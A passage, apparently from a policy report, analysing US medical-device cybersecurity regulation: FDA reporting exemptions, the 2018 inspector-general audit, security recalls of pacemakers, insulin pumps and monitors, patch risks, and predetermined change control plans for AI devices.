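The second example concerns an implant such as a pacemaker or defibrillator. A researcher tells the manufacturer that an unauthorised person could reprogram it, and the manufacturer traces the problem to a hard-coded password, written permanently into the software. Nobody is known to have used the flaw. The manufacturer rates its exploitability as moderate, but an attack could kill, so the risk is uncontrolled. The manufacturer notifies the people affected and distributes an emergency patch within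 60 days. Because it does not actively participate in an ISAO, it also reports the fix to FDA under Part 806.

If the same company had been an active ISAO member and met the 30-day condition, it would not have had to file that report, even though the flaw, the patch and the danger to patients would have been the same. The number of security fixes in Part 806 reports therefore depends on ISAO membership as well as on how often implants have dangerous flaws.

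In the third example, a hospital reports that a device failed and a patient was harmed. The manufacturer finds that the exploitation of a previously unknown vulnerability caused the failure and may have contributed to a patient's death. It files an adverse-event report under Part 803. It also notifies customers, develops an emergency patch and reports the fix under Part 806. The exemption does not apply because of the death.

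This example leaves out the hardest step, discovering that someone exploited the device. FDA acknowledges that devices may be unable to detect an attack and may depend on the hospital to monitor its network. It suggests that manufacturers consider features that detect attacks and preserve evidence sound enough for a forensic investigation. Such features would supply the records missing from the glucose-sensor attack. But this is a recommendation in an appendix, and manufacturers can ignore it without breaking any rule.

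### Applying the guidance to the four test events

Under the guidance, the usual adverse-event rules still apply when an attacker injures a patient by changing an infusion pump's dose. If the manufacturer discovers the attack, it must also report the security fix, because it knows of a serious injury associated with the vulnerability.

Nothing in the guidance prompts the technician to call the manufacturer about the ventilator that someone tampered with in a storeroom. If the technician does call, the call is a cybersecurity signal, and the manufacturer would almost certainly rate the risk as uncontrolled. But the exemption's first condition concerns only deaths and serious adverse events, so a company that knows of a real attack can still qualify if the attack hurt nobody. Part 803's malfunction reporting requirements still apply, because the exemption does not cover them.

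The guidance matters most for a vulnerability that no one has exploited yet, such as one that lets a pacemaker accept commands from any nearby radio. Part 806 applies only once a company decides to act, but the guidance's 30-day and 60-day periods begin when the company learns of the flaw, so the company can't wait indefinitely and still claim the exemption. FDA also warns that if an uncontrolled risk is left in place, the device may violate the law and the agency could take enforcement action.

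If someone alters a patient's CT scan and nobody suspects it, there is no signal to start either adverse-event reporting or the security process. The security process could still stop such attacks by accident, without anyone learning that they happened, if a researcher finds the weakness the attacker used and the manufacturer fixes it. Adverse-event reporting has no equivalent benefit.

A weakness might be in the AI model itself, which a tiny change to an image can fool. This seems to fit FDA's definition of a vulnerability, which covers any weakness in an information system that a threat could exploit. It is much harder to fix than an open port, because the manufacturer might need to retrain and retest the model within 60 days, and the new model might be vulnerable to slightly different images. A compensating control, such as comparing each scan with a protected original, may be more realistic.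 Scoring the vulnerability is also harder, because the difficulty of the attack depends on how much the attacker knows about the model and whether they can practise on a similar one.

### Faster fixes, but a thinner public record

The best argument for the exemption is that it encourages companies to fix flaws quickly. Part 806 sets no deadline for starting a correction, whereas the exemption rewards companies for warning customers within a month and distributing a fix within two. Companies may also be less reluctant to patch a serious flaw if they can avoid the paperwork and bad publicity of a recall.

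The other main benefit is that an ISAO can warn other companies about a flaw before an attacker tries it elsewhere. Many devices contain the same commercial or open-source software, so a flaw that one company finds may also affect its competitors' products. A Part 806 report goes to FDA, which would then have to work out who else was affected. FDA has signed agreements with several ISAOs to give manufacturers a way to share vulnerabilities and emerging threats with the agency.

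It is difficult to tell how well this has worked, because companies that use the exemption don't file the reports that would show how quickly they fixed their products. Hospitals also may not install a patch once it is distributed, and the exemption does not require every device to have it within the 60 days. FDA asks manufacturers to follow up with users after that where necessary.

The exemption mainly disadvantages people outside the system. An independent researcher who repeated the 2012 search would find no Part 806 report for a dangerous flaw that a company had handled under the exemption. Companies can also ask to have the information they give an ISAO treated as protected critical infrastructure information. If it qualifies, the law shields it from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators and people suing the company can't use it.

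Customers still receive a warning, and the researcher who found the flaw may publish it. Government cybersecurity agencies also issue public advisories about some devices. But these records are scattered, and the advisories don't usually include what happened to patients. If the exemption speeds up fixes, it probably makes patients safer overall. FDA could keep most of that benefit and make the public record more complete by asking for a short report after the fix is available.

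Even if FDA abolished the exemption, the manufacturer would still decide whether its own product's risk is controlled, and a controlled rating removes both the duty to report and the deadlines. The manufacturer knows the device best but also has the most to gain from a lenient rating. FDA can inspect the company's written reasons for not reporting, but only if an inspector knows to ask for them.

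### The inspector general's audit

FDA needs people and procedures to receive vulnerability information that arrives outside the normal reports. A 2018 audit by the inspector general of HHS, FDA's parent department, found that FDA's plans and processes for dealing with security compromises in devices were "deficient" (HHS OIG, *The Food and Drug Administration's Policies and Procedures Should Better Address Postmarket*).

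FDA had set up a group of device security experts in 2013 but had not given it even a shared mailbox for receiving information about vulnerabilities, although other parts of the device centre had mailboxes for complaints. The group had no online form for outsiders and no defined way to share sensitive details securely. Its relationship with the Department of Homeland Security's response team for industrial systems was informal. Two of FDA's 19 district offices had no written procedures for recalls of devices with security weaknesses.

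FDA had also not properly rehearsed for an attack on devices. It had taken part in two emergency exercises. One simulated an accident at a nuclear power plant, and the other simulated cyberattacks on several industries. FDA noted afterwards that the second did not involve potential harm to patients.

The auditors found no evidence that FDA had mishandled a reported security event or responded too slowly. They criticized its preparation, concluding that weak procedures left it open to delays and poor analysis. But a review of reported events can't show how many others never reached the agency. That possibility is more worrying because the experts have no mailbox for receiving reports.

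FDA agreed with all four final recommendations but rejected some of the conclusions behind them. It denied failing to assess the risk and denied that its existing procedures were insufficient. Citeline's *Gaps Remain In US FDA's Response Procedures For Cybersecurity Events, OIG Says* quotes the top cybersecurity official at FDA's device centre calling the audit "incomplete and inaccurate". HHS OIG stood by its findings.

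FDA had dealt with several of the problems by the time the audit came out. In December 2017 it adopted a procedure for receiving and tracking cybersecurity signals and expanded its definition of an emergency to include certain attacks. It announced a formal partnership with the Department of Homeland Security in October 2018, the month the audit was published. FDA still seems to lack a form for independent researchers.

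### Section 524B and the 2026 guidance

Congress made some of FDA's advice compulsory in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section took effect on 29 March 2023 and applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so a device with only a USB port can qualify.

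A company that applies to sell a cyber device must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. It must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the device. When someone discovers a flaw in a common component, the manufacturer and hospitals can use the list to check which products contain that component.

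The law also requires manufacturers to patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify, and to patch critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, without waiting for the next cycle. The term "uncontrolled risk" comes from the 2016 guidance, and FDA refers manufacturers to that guidance for its meaning. Failing to meet these patching requirements is a prohibited act under federal law.

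None of these provisions requires a manufacturer to report each vulnerability to FDA. The law therefore adds little to the public record, though it puts more pressure on companies to fix flaws. It also takes time to cover older devices, because its duties apply when a company submits a new application or seeks authorisation for a change to an existing device. FDA recommends that the company then describe any uncontrolled risks it has fixed since the last authorisation, so the agency may eventually learn of a fix that the company never reported under Part 806.

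FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains how to meet the requirements before sale. It replaced a version from June 2025, mainly to match new rules on manufacturers' quality systems. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the agency issued the revision under a procedure for minor policy changes and technical clarifications.

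The 2026 guidance recommends that companies measure what share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch took, and how long the patch then took to reach all devices in use. These figures would show whether fixes are getting to patients. But companies would send the figures to FDA in applications and some annual reports, so outsiders may not see them.

One part of this guidance fits AI poorly. FDA recommends less security documentation for changes that are unlikely to affect security, and its examples include a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. This makes sense for conventional software, but retraining an AI model can change which altered scans will fool it without changing its structure or connections. Retraining could also introduce poisoned data. Manufacturers should probably not treat retraining as a low-risk change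 for security, even if FDA authorised it in advance under a predetermined change control plan.

The 2016 guidance remains in force. FDA still lists it as final on its cybersecurity page, describes the 2026 document as a supplement to it, and refers manufacturers to it for deciding whether a vulnerability requires a Part 806 report. In a new cover note, FDA warns that the guidance predates the current quality-system rules and encourages manufacturers to check those rules as well.

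### How Korea and the European Union differ

Other regulators have also separated device safety from security. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) compared ten laws and guidance documents from Korea, the United States and the European Union. It found that all three jurisdictions define cybersecurity similarly, but that safety reporting mostly depends on harm to patients. Vulnerabilities and near misses tend to go through parallel security processes run by other institutions.

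| | What triggers a device safety report | An attack on a device that injures nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Death, a life-threatening condition, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect | The manufacturer must report it |
| United States | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if repeated | No specific duty to report attacks |
| European Union | An incident that led or might lead to death, a serious decline in health or a serious public health threat | No specific duty for devices, but some organisations must report under general cybersecurity law |

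Korea is an exception. Since April 2025, manufacturers have had to report electronic intrusions to healthcare providers, users and the head of the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety. Korean law defines an intrusion as any act that affects a digital medical device's safety, efficacy or performance through methods such as hacking, viruses or strong electromagnetic interference. The manufacturer of the storeroom ventilator would have to report the tampering without first deciding whether a repeat would likely injure someone.

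The Korean rule still depends on the hospital telling the manufacturer, because reporting by healthcare providers is voluntary. It would probably not cover the pacemaker with an unexploited flaw either, since nobody has yet done anything to affect the device. Incidents that start outside the device also go to a separate body, the Korea Internet & Security Agency, and the rules set up no joint process for connecting them with patient-safety reports. Jung and Son expect the breadth of the duty to create a gap between policy and practice.

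In the European Union, device regulators handle a cyberattack when it qualifies as a serious incident. Otherwise, it usually falls under the NIS2 Directive, a general law on the security of important organisations, which can include hospitals and device manufacturers. A data breach may also have to be reported under privacy law. An attack that spreads from a hospital's network to its scanners could therefore be reported to several authorities, none of which sees the whole event.

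Part 803 covers dangerous malfunctions that have hurt nobody, and Part 806 can require a report about a flaw that nobody has exploited. Jung and Son therefore go too far when they describe American reporting as capturing security events only once patients come to harm. The European definition also includes incidents that might lead to harm. Both systems cover actual or potential injury, but they can miss security events whose danger to patients is unclear. Jung and Son's study examined documents, without interviews or incident counts, so it can show gaps in the rules but not how often attacks fall into them.

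To connect the two kinds of reporting, Jung and Son propose that hospitals set up committees of clinicians, engineers and security specialists. When a device behaved suspiciously, the committee would inform the national cybersecurity agency and work with the manufacturer to flag any behaviour outside the limits the manufacturer had set in advance. This would put someone who might suspect tampering close to the patient, where the present system most needs them. But the reporting would be voluntary, and a small hospital may have nobody with the expertise to serve.

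## Security recalls of pacemakers, insulin pumps and patient monitors

FDA's security guidance gives manufacturers good reasons to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Most of these fixes leave no public record, but FDA has issued public warnings about some flaws. Three of these warnings concerned pacemakers, insulin pumps and patient monitors, and FDA knew of no injuries when it issued them.

### Abbott's pacemaker update

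In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, published a report on security flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). MedSec, a security research company, had found the flaws in the pacemakers, according to *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

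The advisory describes three flaws. A person near the patient could get past the pacemaker's authentication and send it commands. They could also drain its battery by repeatedly sending "wake-up" signals. Two older models transmitted patient information without encryption. CISA scored the flaws 7.5, 5.3 and 3.1 out of 10 for severity, and thought an attacker would need a high level of skill.

Muddy Waters had said that one attack would crash the devices. Das, Siroky and colleagues (2021) write in *Cybersecurity: The need for data and patient safety with cardiac implantable electronic devices* that other people reproduced this attack and found that the implant's basic functions kept working. They considered the battery attack more serious.

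The company began fixing the flaws in January 2017, when it patched Merlin@home, the bedside unit that reads the implant and sends the data to a doctor. In late August 2017, under the name of Abbott, which had taken over St. Jude, it released new firmware (software embedded in the hardware) for the pacemakers. This was a year after the Muddy Waters report, and FDA's guidance allows only 60 days for an unreported fix. FDA approved the update as a recall, specifically a corrective action, according to CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*.

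The update did not require surgery. A clinician could install it in about three minutes, and afterwards any device trying to communicate with the pacemaker needed authorisation. According to FDA, 465,000 pacemakers were affected in the United States, and SC Magazine cites a BBC figure of 745,000 worldwide. FDA split the recall into several numbered records. One Class II record covers 529,912 units, according to RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-0030-2018*.

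A 2020 study by Saxon and colleagues found that only 24% of the company's active implants had the firmware update, according to *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* (Qian, Channels and colleagues, 2022). That figure includes defibrillators, whose update came out in April 2018. The patch for the bedside units installed automatically over the internet and reached nearly all of those in use.

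At least one of the pacemaker recall records closed in 2020, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0037-2018*, but a closed recall doesn't show that most patients have the fix.

### Insulin pumps that Medtronic could not update

On 27 June 2019 Medtronic recalled a group of older MiniMed insulin pumps. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) warned that a person nearby could connect wirelessly to a pump and change its settings. Too much insulin could cause dangerously low blood sugar, and stopping it could cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. FDA knew of no patient harmed in this way.

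FDA wrote that it "has become aware" of the risk, without giving a date or naming the person who found it. Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, had publicly demonstrated an attack on his own Medtronic pump in 2011, though FDA didn't connect the recall to his work in its notice. In August 2018, Medtronic began recalling some MiniMed remote controls over security weaknesses, so it knew of a related problem at least ten months before it recalled the pumps.

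Because Medtronic could not update the pumps, it offered replacements. The recall covered 11 groups of models, three of them sold only outside the United States. About 4,000 American patients used the pumps, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). FDA told patients waiting for a replacement to keep the pump within their control, keep its serial number private, watch their glucose closely and cancel any dose they had not intended, which made them responsible for noticing an attack.

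FDA put the pumps and their remote controls in different recall classes. Its *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT723K Insulin Pump* (2020) lists one of the pump models in Class II. MedTech Dive (2019) reported that in November 2019 FDA put the remote controls, of which Medtronic had recalled more than 1,100, in Class I, the most serious category. It is hard to see why a flaw in the pump should be less serious than one in its accessory.

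There seems to be no public figure for how many patients switched pumps. In January 2023, three and a half years after its first letter, Medtronic wrote to customers again with instructions for checking their software version and a list of precautions. FDA lists the recall of the MMT-723K as open, which means that Medtronic has not corrected or removed every unit. The record lists only ten pumps in commerce, so the number of pumps can't explain why the recall is still open. FDA may be keeping the record open until Medtronic has dealt with all the models.

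### Contec monitors: a backdoor or a bad design?

On 30 January 2025, FDA warned about the Contec CMS8000 and Epsimed MN-120, which display patients' vital signs in hospitals and homes. An intruder could take control of these monitors remotely or collect patients' personal information. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) describes a backdoor in the monitors' software, a hidden way around the security controls.

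Security specialists disagreed about whether the Contec monitor contained a backdoor. An anonymous researcher had reported the flaws to the government's cybersecurity agency, which examined the monitor's software. The agency found that the monitor could contact a fixed internet address, fetch files from it and overwrite its own files. It could also send patient data to that address, which belonged to a university and had no apparent connection with Contec. The agency called this function a backdoor, arguing that it didn't check the files or track versions as a genuine update system would.

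Researchers at Claroty, which specialises in the security of industrial and medical equipment, thought it was more likely an insecure design. They pointed out that the monitor's manuals included the same address, with instructions for hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. The data would stay inside a hospital that followed these instructions, but otherwise the monitor might try to connect to the address on the public internet.

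Claroty's explanation seems more likely, since someone planting a secret backdoor would have little reason to print its address in the manual. But the monitors were dangerous either way, and FDA could act without deciding which explanation was right. A recall depends on whether a device breaks the law or endangers health, not on the manufacturer's motives. The immediate remedy was also the same under both explanations. According to Menon, FDA recommended unplugging the network cable, switching off wireless connections and monitoring patients locally until a patch became available.

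FDA doesn't need a settled cause for a recall either. Its recall records list the cause as "Device Design" for the MiniMed pump but "Unknown/Undetermined by firm" for Abbott's pacemakers, even though CISA had published an account of the pacemakers' flaws when Abbott released the update.

Intent matters more when a hospital decides what to do next. A competent patch should solve the problem if Contec made a mistake, but if someone at the company planted the function, the hospital would have little reason to trust a patch from Contec and should also examine its other Contec equipment. A recall can quickly get a dangerous monitor off the network, but it doesn't require anyone to investigate the motive.

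| | Abbott pacemakers | MiniMed insulin pumps | Contec monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the flaws | MedSec | FDA's notice names nobody | An anonymous researcher |
| Public disclosure | August 2016 | June 2019 for the recalled models | January 2025 |
| Injuries known to FDA | None | None | None |
| FDA category | Class II recall | Class II recall | Safety communication |
| Devices or patients | About 465,000 devices in the US | About 4,000 US patients | No figure in FDA's summary |
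| Remedy | Firmware update at a clinic | Replacement pump | Disconnect from networks until a patch is ready |
| Uptake | 24% of the company's implants by 2020 | No figure; recall listed as open | No figure |

### Who found the flaws in FDA's 18 alerts

The Contec warning was the last of FDA's 18 cybersecurity communications. Menon reviewed all 18 and, like FDA, reports no confirmed patient injuries. Nearly all the alerts describe weaknesses that someone could exploit, although the review's title refers to "breaches". The review classes 17 of the 18 as high severity without using a formal scoring system. These include the pacemaker alert, which covers a flaw that CISA scored at only 3.1.

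Menon also describes a surge, from four alerts in 2013–2017 to 14 in 2018–2025, but the dates suggest that it ended in 2022. Thirteen of the later 14 came between April 2018 and September 2022, and the Contec warning is the only one since. FDA was still adding other items to the same web page in June 2026. It seems unlikely that devices suddenly became secure. Companies may now handle more flaws without a public warning, or FDA may have become more selective.

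FDA's summaries rarely identify the person who found a flaw. Adding details from CISA, Menon, and Das and colleagues shows who found or disclosed the flaws in seven of the alerts.

| Alert | Product | Who found or disclosed the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Hospira infusion pumps | An independent researcher |
| January 2017 | St. Jude heart implants and bedside units | An independent research firm |
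| August 2017 | Abbott (formerly St. Jude) pacemakers | MedSec |
| October 2018 | Medtronic programmers for heart implants | Two outside researchers, Rios and Butts |
| October 2019 | Devices using IPnet networking software (the "Urgent/11" flaws) | A security firm |
| August 2021 | Devices using BlackBerry's QNX operating system | Disclosed by BlackBerry |
| January 2025 | Contec and Epsimed monitors | An anonymous researcher |

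The two alerts from 2017 came from the same research, so the table includes five separate discoveries by outsiders. None of the seven alerts began with a report of an injured patient.

Reports of device failures did contribute to an eighth alert, in April 2018, on the company's implantable defibrillators. According to Menon, the alert followed reports of batteries that drained quickly because lithium clusters had formed inside them. A defibrillator with a flat battery can't deliver a life-saving shock. Abbott released one update that warned patients of rapid battery drain and closed the security holes.

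Reports revealed the battery fault, but the security flaws were almost certainly discovered through the 2016 research. Draining the battery was one of the main harms an attacker could cause in these devices, so a report of a flat battery could not have shown whether lithium or an attacker had drained it.

A more typical recall begins after patients have been harmed. Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* describes pacemakers that could get stuck in a safety mode that did not regulate the heart properly. By the time a software update was ready, the fault had been linked to more than 800 injuries and two deaths.

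### How many security recalls there have been

FDA's undated infographic *Medical Device Cybersecurity* reports 68 cybersecurity-related recalls "over the past decade". That period is probably about 2013 to 2023, because FDA made the infographic for the tenth anniversary of its device security team, which it set up in 2013. The infographic also reports 17 safety alerts, the same number as on FDA's list before the Contec warning.

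That comes to about seven security recalls a year. Kramer and colleagues' count for 2009 to 2011 averages more than 700 device recalls of all kinds a year. The periods differ, and the counting methods may too, but security problems probably account for only around 1% of device recalls.

It is also unclear what FDA counted as one recall. The pacemaker update alone has at least two recall numbers, so 68 numbered records could represent far fewer separate problems.

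According to the same infographic, FDA and its partners dealt with 479 vulnerabilities, about seven for every recall. The difference is probably partly because one recall can cover several vulnerabilities, as in the pacemaker case, and because companies generally don't have to report a fix when they consider the risk controlled.

FDA also says that it managed 13 cybersecurity incidents involving medical devices, without saying what they were. Its statement that it knows of no injuries or deliberate targeting applies only to the 18 cases on its list of alerts. The same may be true of the 13 incidents, but FDA doesn't say so there.

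### Devices that nobody studies

Security recalls seem to work largely because they can happen before anyone is injured. A researcher can test a device before anyone attacks it and explain the flaw in terms an engineer can act on.

The evidence for this comes mainly from five discoveries. FDA's alerts probably overstate the share of flaws that outsiders find, because there may be no alert when a manufacturer finds a flaw in its own product and fixes it quietly. Still, the alerts show that outside research can lead to a recall without any adverse-event reports.

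Security flaws in a device may never lead to a warning if nobody has studied it. Twelve of the 18 alerts each concern a single company's products, and seven of those twelve are about Abbott (or St. Jude) or Medtronic, two of the four main makers of heart implants. The other two, Boston Scientific and Biotronik, have no alert of their own on the list.

The lack of an FDA alert is poor evidence that a maker's devices are secure. WhiteScope, a security firm, examined pacemaker systems from the four largest makers and found potential weak spots common to the devices, such as passwords written into the software. Every maker also had thousands of outdated software libraries, according to FDAnews' *Cardiac Devices Pose Cybersecurity Challenges, Study Finds*. WhiteScope's totals may exaggerate the danger, because an outdated library doesn't always give an attacker a way in, but the firm still found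 problems at all four makers.

Researchers also need a device to test and a reason to test it. Das and colleagues note that the devices doctors use to program heart implants are easy to buy on eBay. In the St. Jude case, Muddy Waters stood to profit if the report pushed down the company's share price. Few researchers are likely to have the same access to a specialised laboratory analyser, or the same incentive to study one.

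By the time researchers find a flaw in a device, hospitals may already have used it for years. Bracciale, Loreti and Bianchi (2023), in *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services*, matched 92 million public purchase records from 36 countries with government security advisories. Among affected devices bought before their flaws were disclosed, an average of 3.2 years passed between purchase and disclosure.

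### Why FDA has confirmed no injuries

None of the 18 cases had a confirmed injury, which could mean that the fixes prevented attacks, that few people wanted to carry one out, or that attacks happened and nobody recognised them.

Patching only partly protected Abbott's implants. The patch for the bedside units reached nearly everyone and made it harder to attack an implant through them. But three-quarters of the implants still lacked the new firmware in 2020, and an attacker close enough to a patient could have exploited the flaws in many of them.

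More likely, few people tried. An attacker would need considerable skill, a reason to hurt a particular patient and a way to get close to them. Someone with that motive and opportunity would usually have easier methods.

Unrecognised attacks are more plausible where attacks are easier or look like normal activity. In January 2020 the FDA warned about flaws in GE Healthcare's central monitoring stations that could let an attacker interfere with patient alarms. Menon notes that an attack might go undetected because it could look like normal network communication.

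Log4j, a software component, is a better example because criminals were already exploiting a flaw in it. In December 2021 FDA described "active, widespread exploitation" across industries and warned that the flaw could make some medical devices unavailable, but it knew of no confirmed adverse events involving devices. Attackers may have missed medical devices entirely, or some devices may have failed and hospital staff may have restarted them without investigating. The alerts alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

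### When the update carries a risk of its own

A firmware update can disrupt a pacemaker that keeps someone alive. Sophos reported that Abbott, in its letter to doctors, used earlier updates to estimate that 0.161% of devices would return to their old firmware after an incomplete update, 0.023% would lose their settings and 0.003% would stop working completely. According to CISA, Abbott's medical advisory board advised doctors to discuss the risks with each patient. For patients who depend on their pacemaker for every heartbeat, the board suggested considering doing the update at a clinic that could provide temporary pacing and replace the device if necessary.

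The worst outcome occurred about as often as Abbott had estimated. According to Qian and colleagues, Saxon and colleagues found that 9 of 220,500 pacemakers and 8 of 196,800 defibrillators needed replacement because of the update, or about 1 in 24,500 of each. At that rate, updating all 465,000 affected pacemakers in the United States would lead to about 19 replacements. Judged on security alone, the update would need to prevent a similar amount of harm to be worthwhile.

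*Connected Medical Technology and Cybersecurity Informed Consent* points out that doctors may know how often a security patch fails but not how likely an attack is, so some may advise patients to refuse the patch. Dr. Pimentel, a cardiologist at The University of Kansas Health System, said of Abbott's update, "We do not encourage our patients to add the security patch." He considered a new pacing problem a far greater risk than a security breach.

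Saxon and colleagues also thought delaying the update was justifiable, because nobody had reported an attack on these devices. This is reasonable up to a point, but it assumes that someone would have recognised and reported an attack. If doctors leave devices unpatched because there are no reports, failing to detect attacks also discourages people from preventing them.

The case Qian's team describes shows that not installing an update can be risky too. A 56-year-old woman was sitting on her couch when her St. Jude defibrillator gave her a painful shock, then another two hours later. Her bedside unit had the security patch, but her implant still had its old firmware. The old firmware treated repeated connections and disconnections between the two devices as a possible cyberattack and switched the implant into a basic backup mode.

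In backup mode, the defibrillator treated any heart rate above 146 beats per minute as dangerous, although her doctors had set the threshold at 160. A month earlier, the implant had recorded a long episode of atrial fibrillation with rates above 150. The doctors concluded that the shocks were most likely a response to atrial fibrillation, which did not require them. They could not confirm this because backup mode did not record her heart rhythm.

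No one attacked the implant, but a feature meant to protect the patient from an attacker probably led to two unnecessary shocks and left her doctors without the recording that could have explained them. In a real attack, the same feature could also have deprived an investigator of evidence. In the new firmware, the implant responds to a suspected attack by turning off its radio until a doctor checks it.

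This kind of false alarm affected between 0.19% and 0.30% of defibrillators of the models concerned, and every case involved old firmware. That is at least 45 times the rate at which defibrillators needed replacement after the update. A false alarm is less serious than a replacement, because doctors can usually reprogram a device in backup mode, as they did for this patient. Still, the update looks worthwhile for these defibrillators even if nobody ever attacks one. The clinic then asked its other patients with old firmware to come in, and all 61 who came received the update without an adverse reaction.

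### Devices and hospitals that a fix does not reach

Replacement is often the only complete remedy for older equipment, as it was for the MiniMed pumps. Fresenius Kabi estimated in 2021 that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps needed new hardware to fix security flaws. According to FDA's recall record, some older Abbott defibrillators could not accept the 2018 firmware, so the company told customers they could permanently disable the radio. This blocks attacks over the radio but also stops the implant from sending data from the patient's home to the doctor. Das and colleagues cite several studies in which remote monitoring improved patients' survival and reduced hospital stays, so patients could lose these benefits to avoid an attack that may never happen.

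A security fix can also lead to another risky practice. Medtronic's programmers could download updates without checking that their private network connection was secure. In October 2018 Medtronic blocked the affected programmers from its update network. Company representatives then had to update them by plugging in a USB drive, the practice that had spread malware to devices at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Blocking the network was probably still right, because one compromised connection could affect many programmers, but the USB drives needed checking too.

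Some devices never get a fix because nobody can find them. A recall notice has to pass from the manufacturer to the hospital and then to the person responsible for the equipment. Bracciale and colleagues describe a recall of mechanical ventilators in which the manufacturer could not account for 8,957 devices after two years. That recall was for a health hazard unrelated to security, but security recalls depend on the same chain of notices. Patches that install automatically avoid much of this problem, which is the main reason the bedside units did so much better than the implants.

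### What carries over to AI devices

None of these cases involved an attack on an AI model, but many of the lessons apply to AI devices, which also contain radios, passwords and ordinary operating systems. An attacker who controls a patient monitor could feed false readings to an AI program that relies on it. A patch for the monitor would protect both the monitor and the program, and security recalls can already deal with flaws of this kind.

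Flaws in the model itself will be harder for outsiders to find. A researcher can buy a pacemaker programmer on eBay and take it apart, but can't buy a model that runs on the manufacturer's server. Elnawawy and colleagues similarly could not obtain the algorithm of a commercial glucose app. Outside testing led to most of the known security alerts, but it may lead to far fewer for AI if outsiders can't test the models.

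Fixes to an AI model could be easier to get to patients, because a company can replace the model on its server for every user at once, without waiting for each patient to visit a clinic. But an automatic update can also change one part of a system without updating another, as happened to the woman with the defibrillator. An insulin pump with safety limits set for an old model might respond badly to doses recommended by a new one, so the manufacturer should test the combination before releasing the update.

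A manufacturer could also recall an AI program without knowing whether someone had sabotaged it. If the program regularly missed tumours in one group of patients, the training data might be poisoned or just unrepresentative, and the manufacturer could withdraw it before anyone knew which. But the company would need to know before repairing the model. Adding more scans from the neglected group might correct an accidental gap in the data, but if someone had planted false examples, the company would have to find and remove them, or the retrained model could learn the same mistake again.

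## Predetermined change control plans

A company that runs an AI model on its own server could replace it for every hospital overnight, but the law may require it to wait. FDA assesses a device at one point in time, and a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. A company that retrains its model every few months might have to apply each time.

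A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a company make changes that FDA has authorised in advance without applying again. In its application to sell the device, the company describes the future changes and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024 and a new version on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025) in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*.

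FDA's current *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) seems to differ little from the 2024 version. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes the August 2025 version, and the three parts, flowchart and six example scenarios it describes match those of 2024.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes. FDA wants a limited number, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining the model to perform better on the same kind of input, accepting input from another make of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. The device must keep its intended use. FDA's hypothetical examples show where it draws the line:

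| Product | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitoring software | Retraining to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
| Skin lesion software | Working with more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using heat-sensing cameras, or selling a version to patients |
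| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs |

The company must also say whether people or software will make each change, and whether all customers will get the same update. Both choices affect security. If one hospital's data are poisoned, an update for all customers would spread the damage to every customer, while a version adapted to that hospital would contain it. Automatic updates remove a person who might notice something odd. FDA will consider plans for automatic changes and suggests setting limits on them. In *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), King & Spalding doubts that the guidance accommodates models that learn continuously,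 because the company must still test the entire device for each change.

The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the company will manage its data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. Developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The company sets the pass mark in advance.

A predetermined change control plan must compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose the plan allows an update to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces. After five updates, the device could be five points less accurate than the one FDA reviewed, even though each update passed. Comparing every version with the original prevents this, and would also make it harder for an attacker to degrade a model a little at a time.

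If an update fails its test and the company can't resolve the failure, the company must record the failure and withhold the update. But it may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if a server crashed during the test, but it lets the company decide which failures count.

The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests address those risks, how the changes would affect one another, and their combined effect.

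### Departing from the plan

A company that makes a listed change by the agreed method only has to document it in its own quality records. FDA does not intend to re-review such changes. If the company later submits an application for another reason, it should include a summary of those changes.

If the company makes a significant change that is not in the plan, or makes a listed change by a different method, it will probably need to submit a new application first. Without one, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. FDA can ask a court to stop sales or have the devices seized. The company does not have to make a planned change, and it can apply for separate authorisation instead of relying on the plan.

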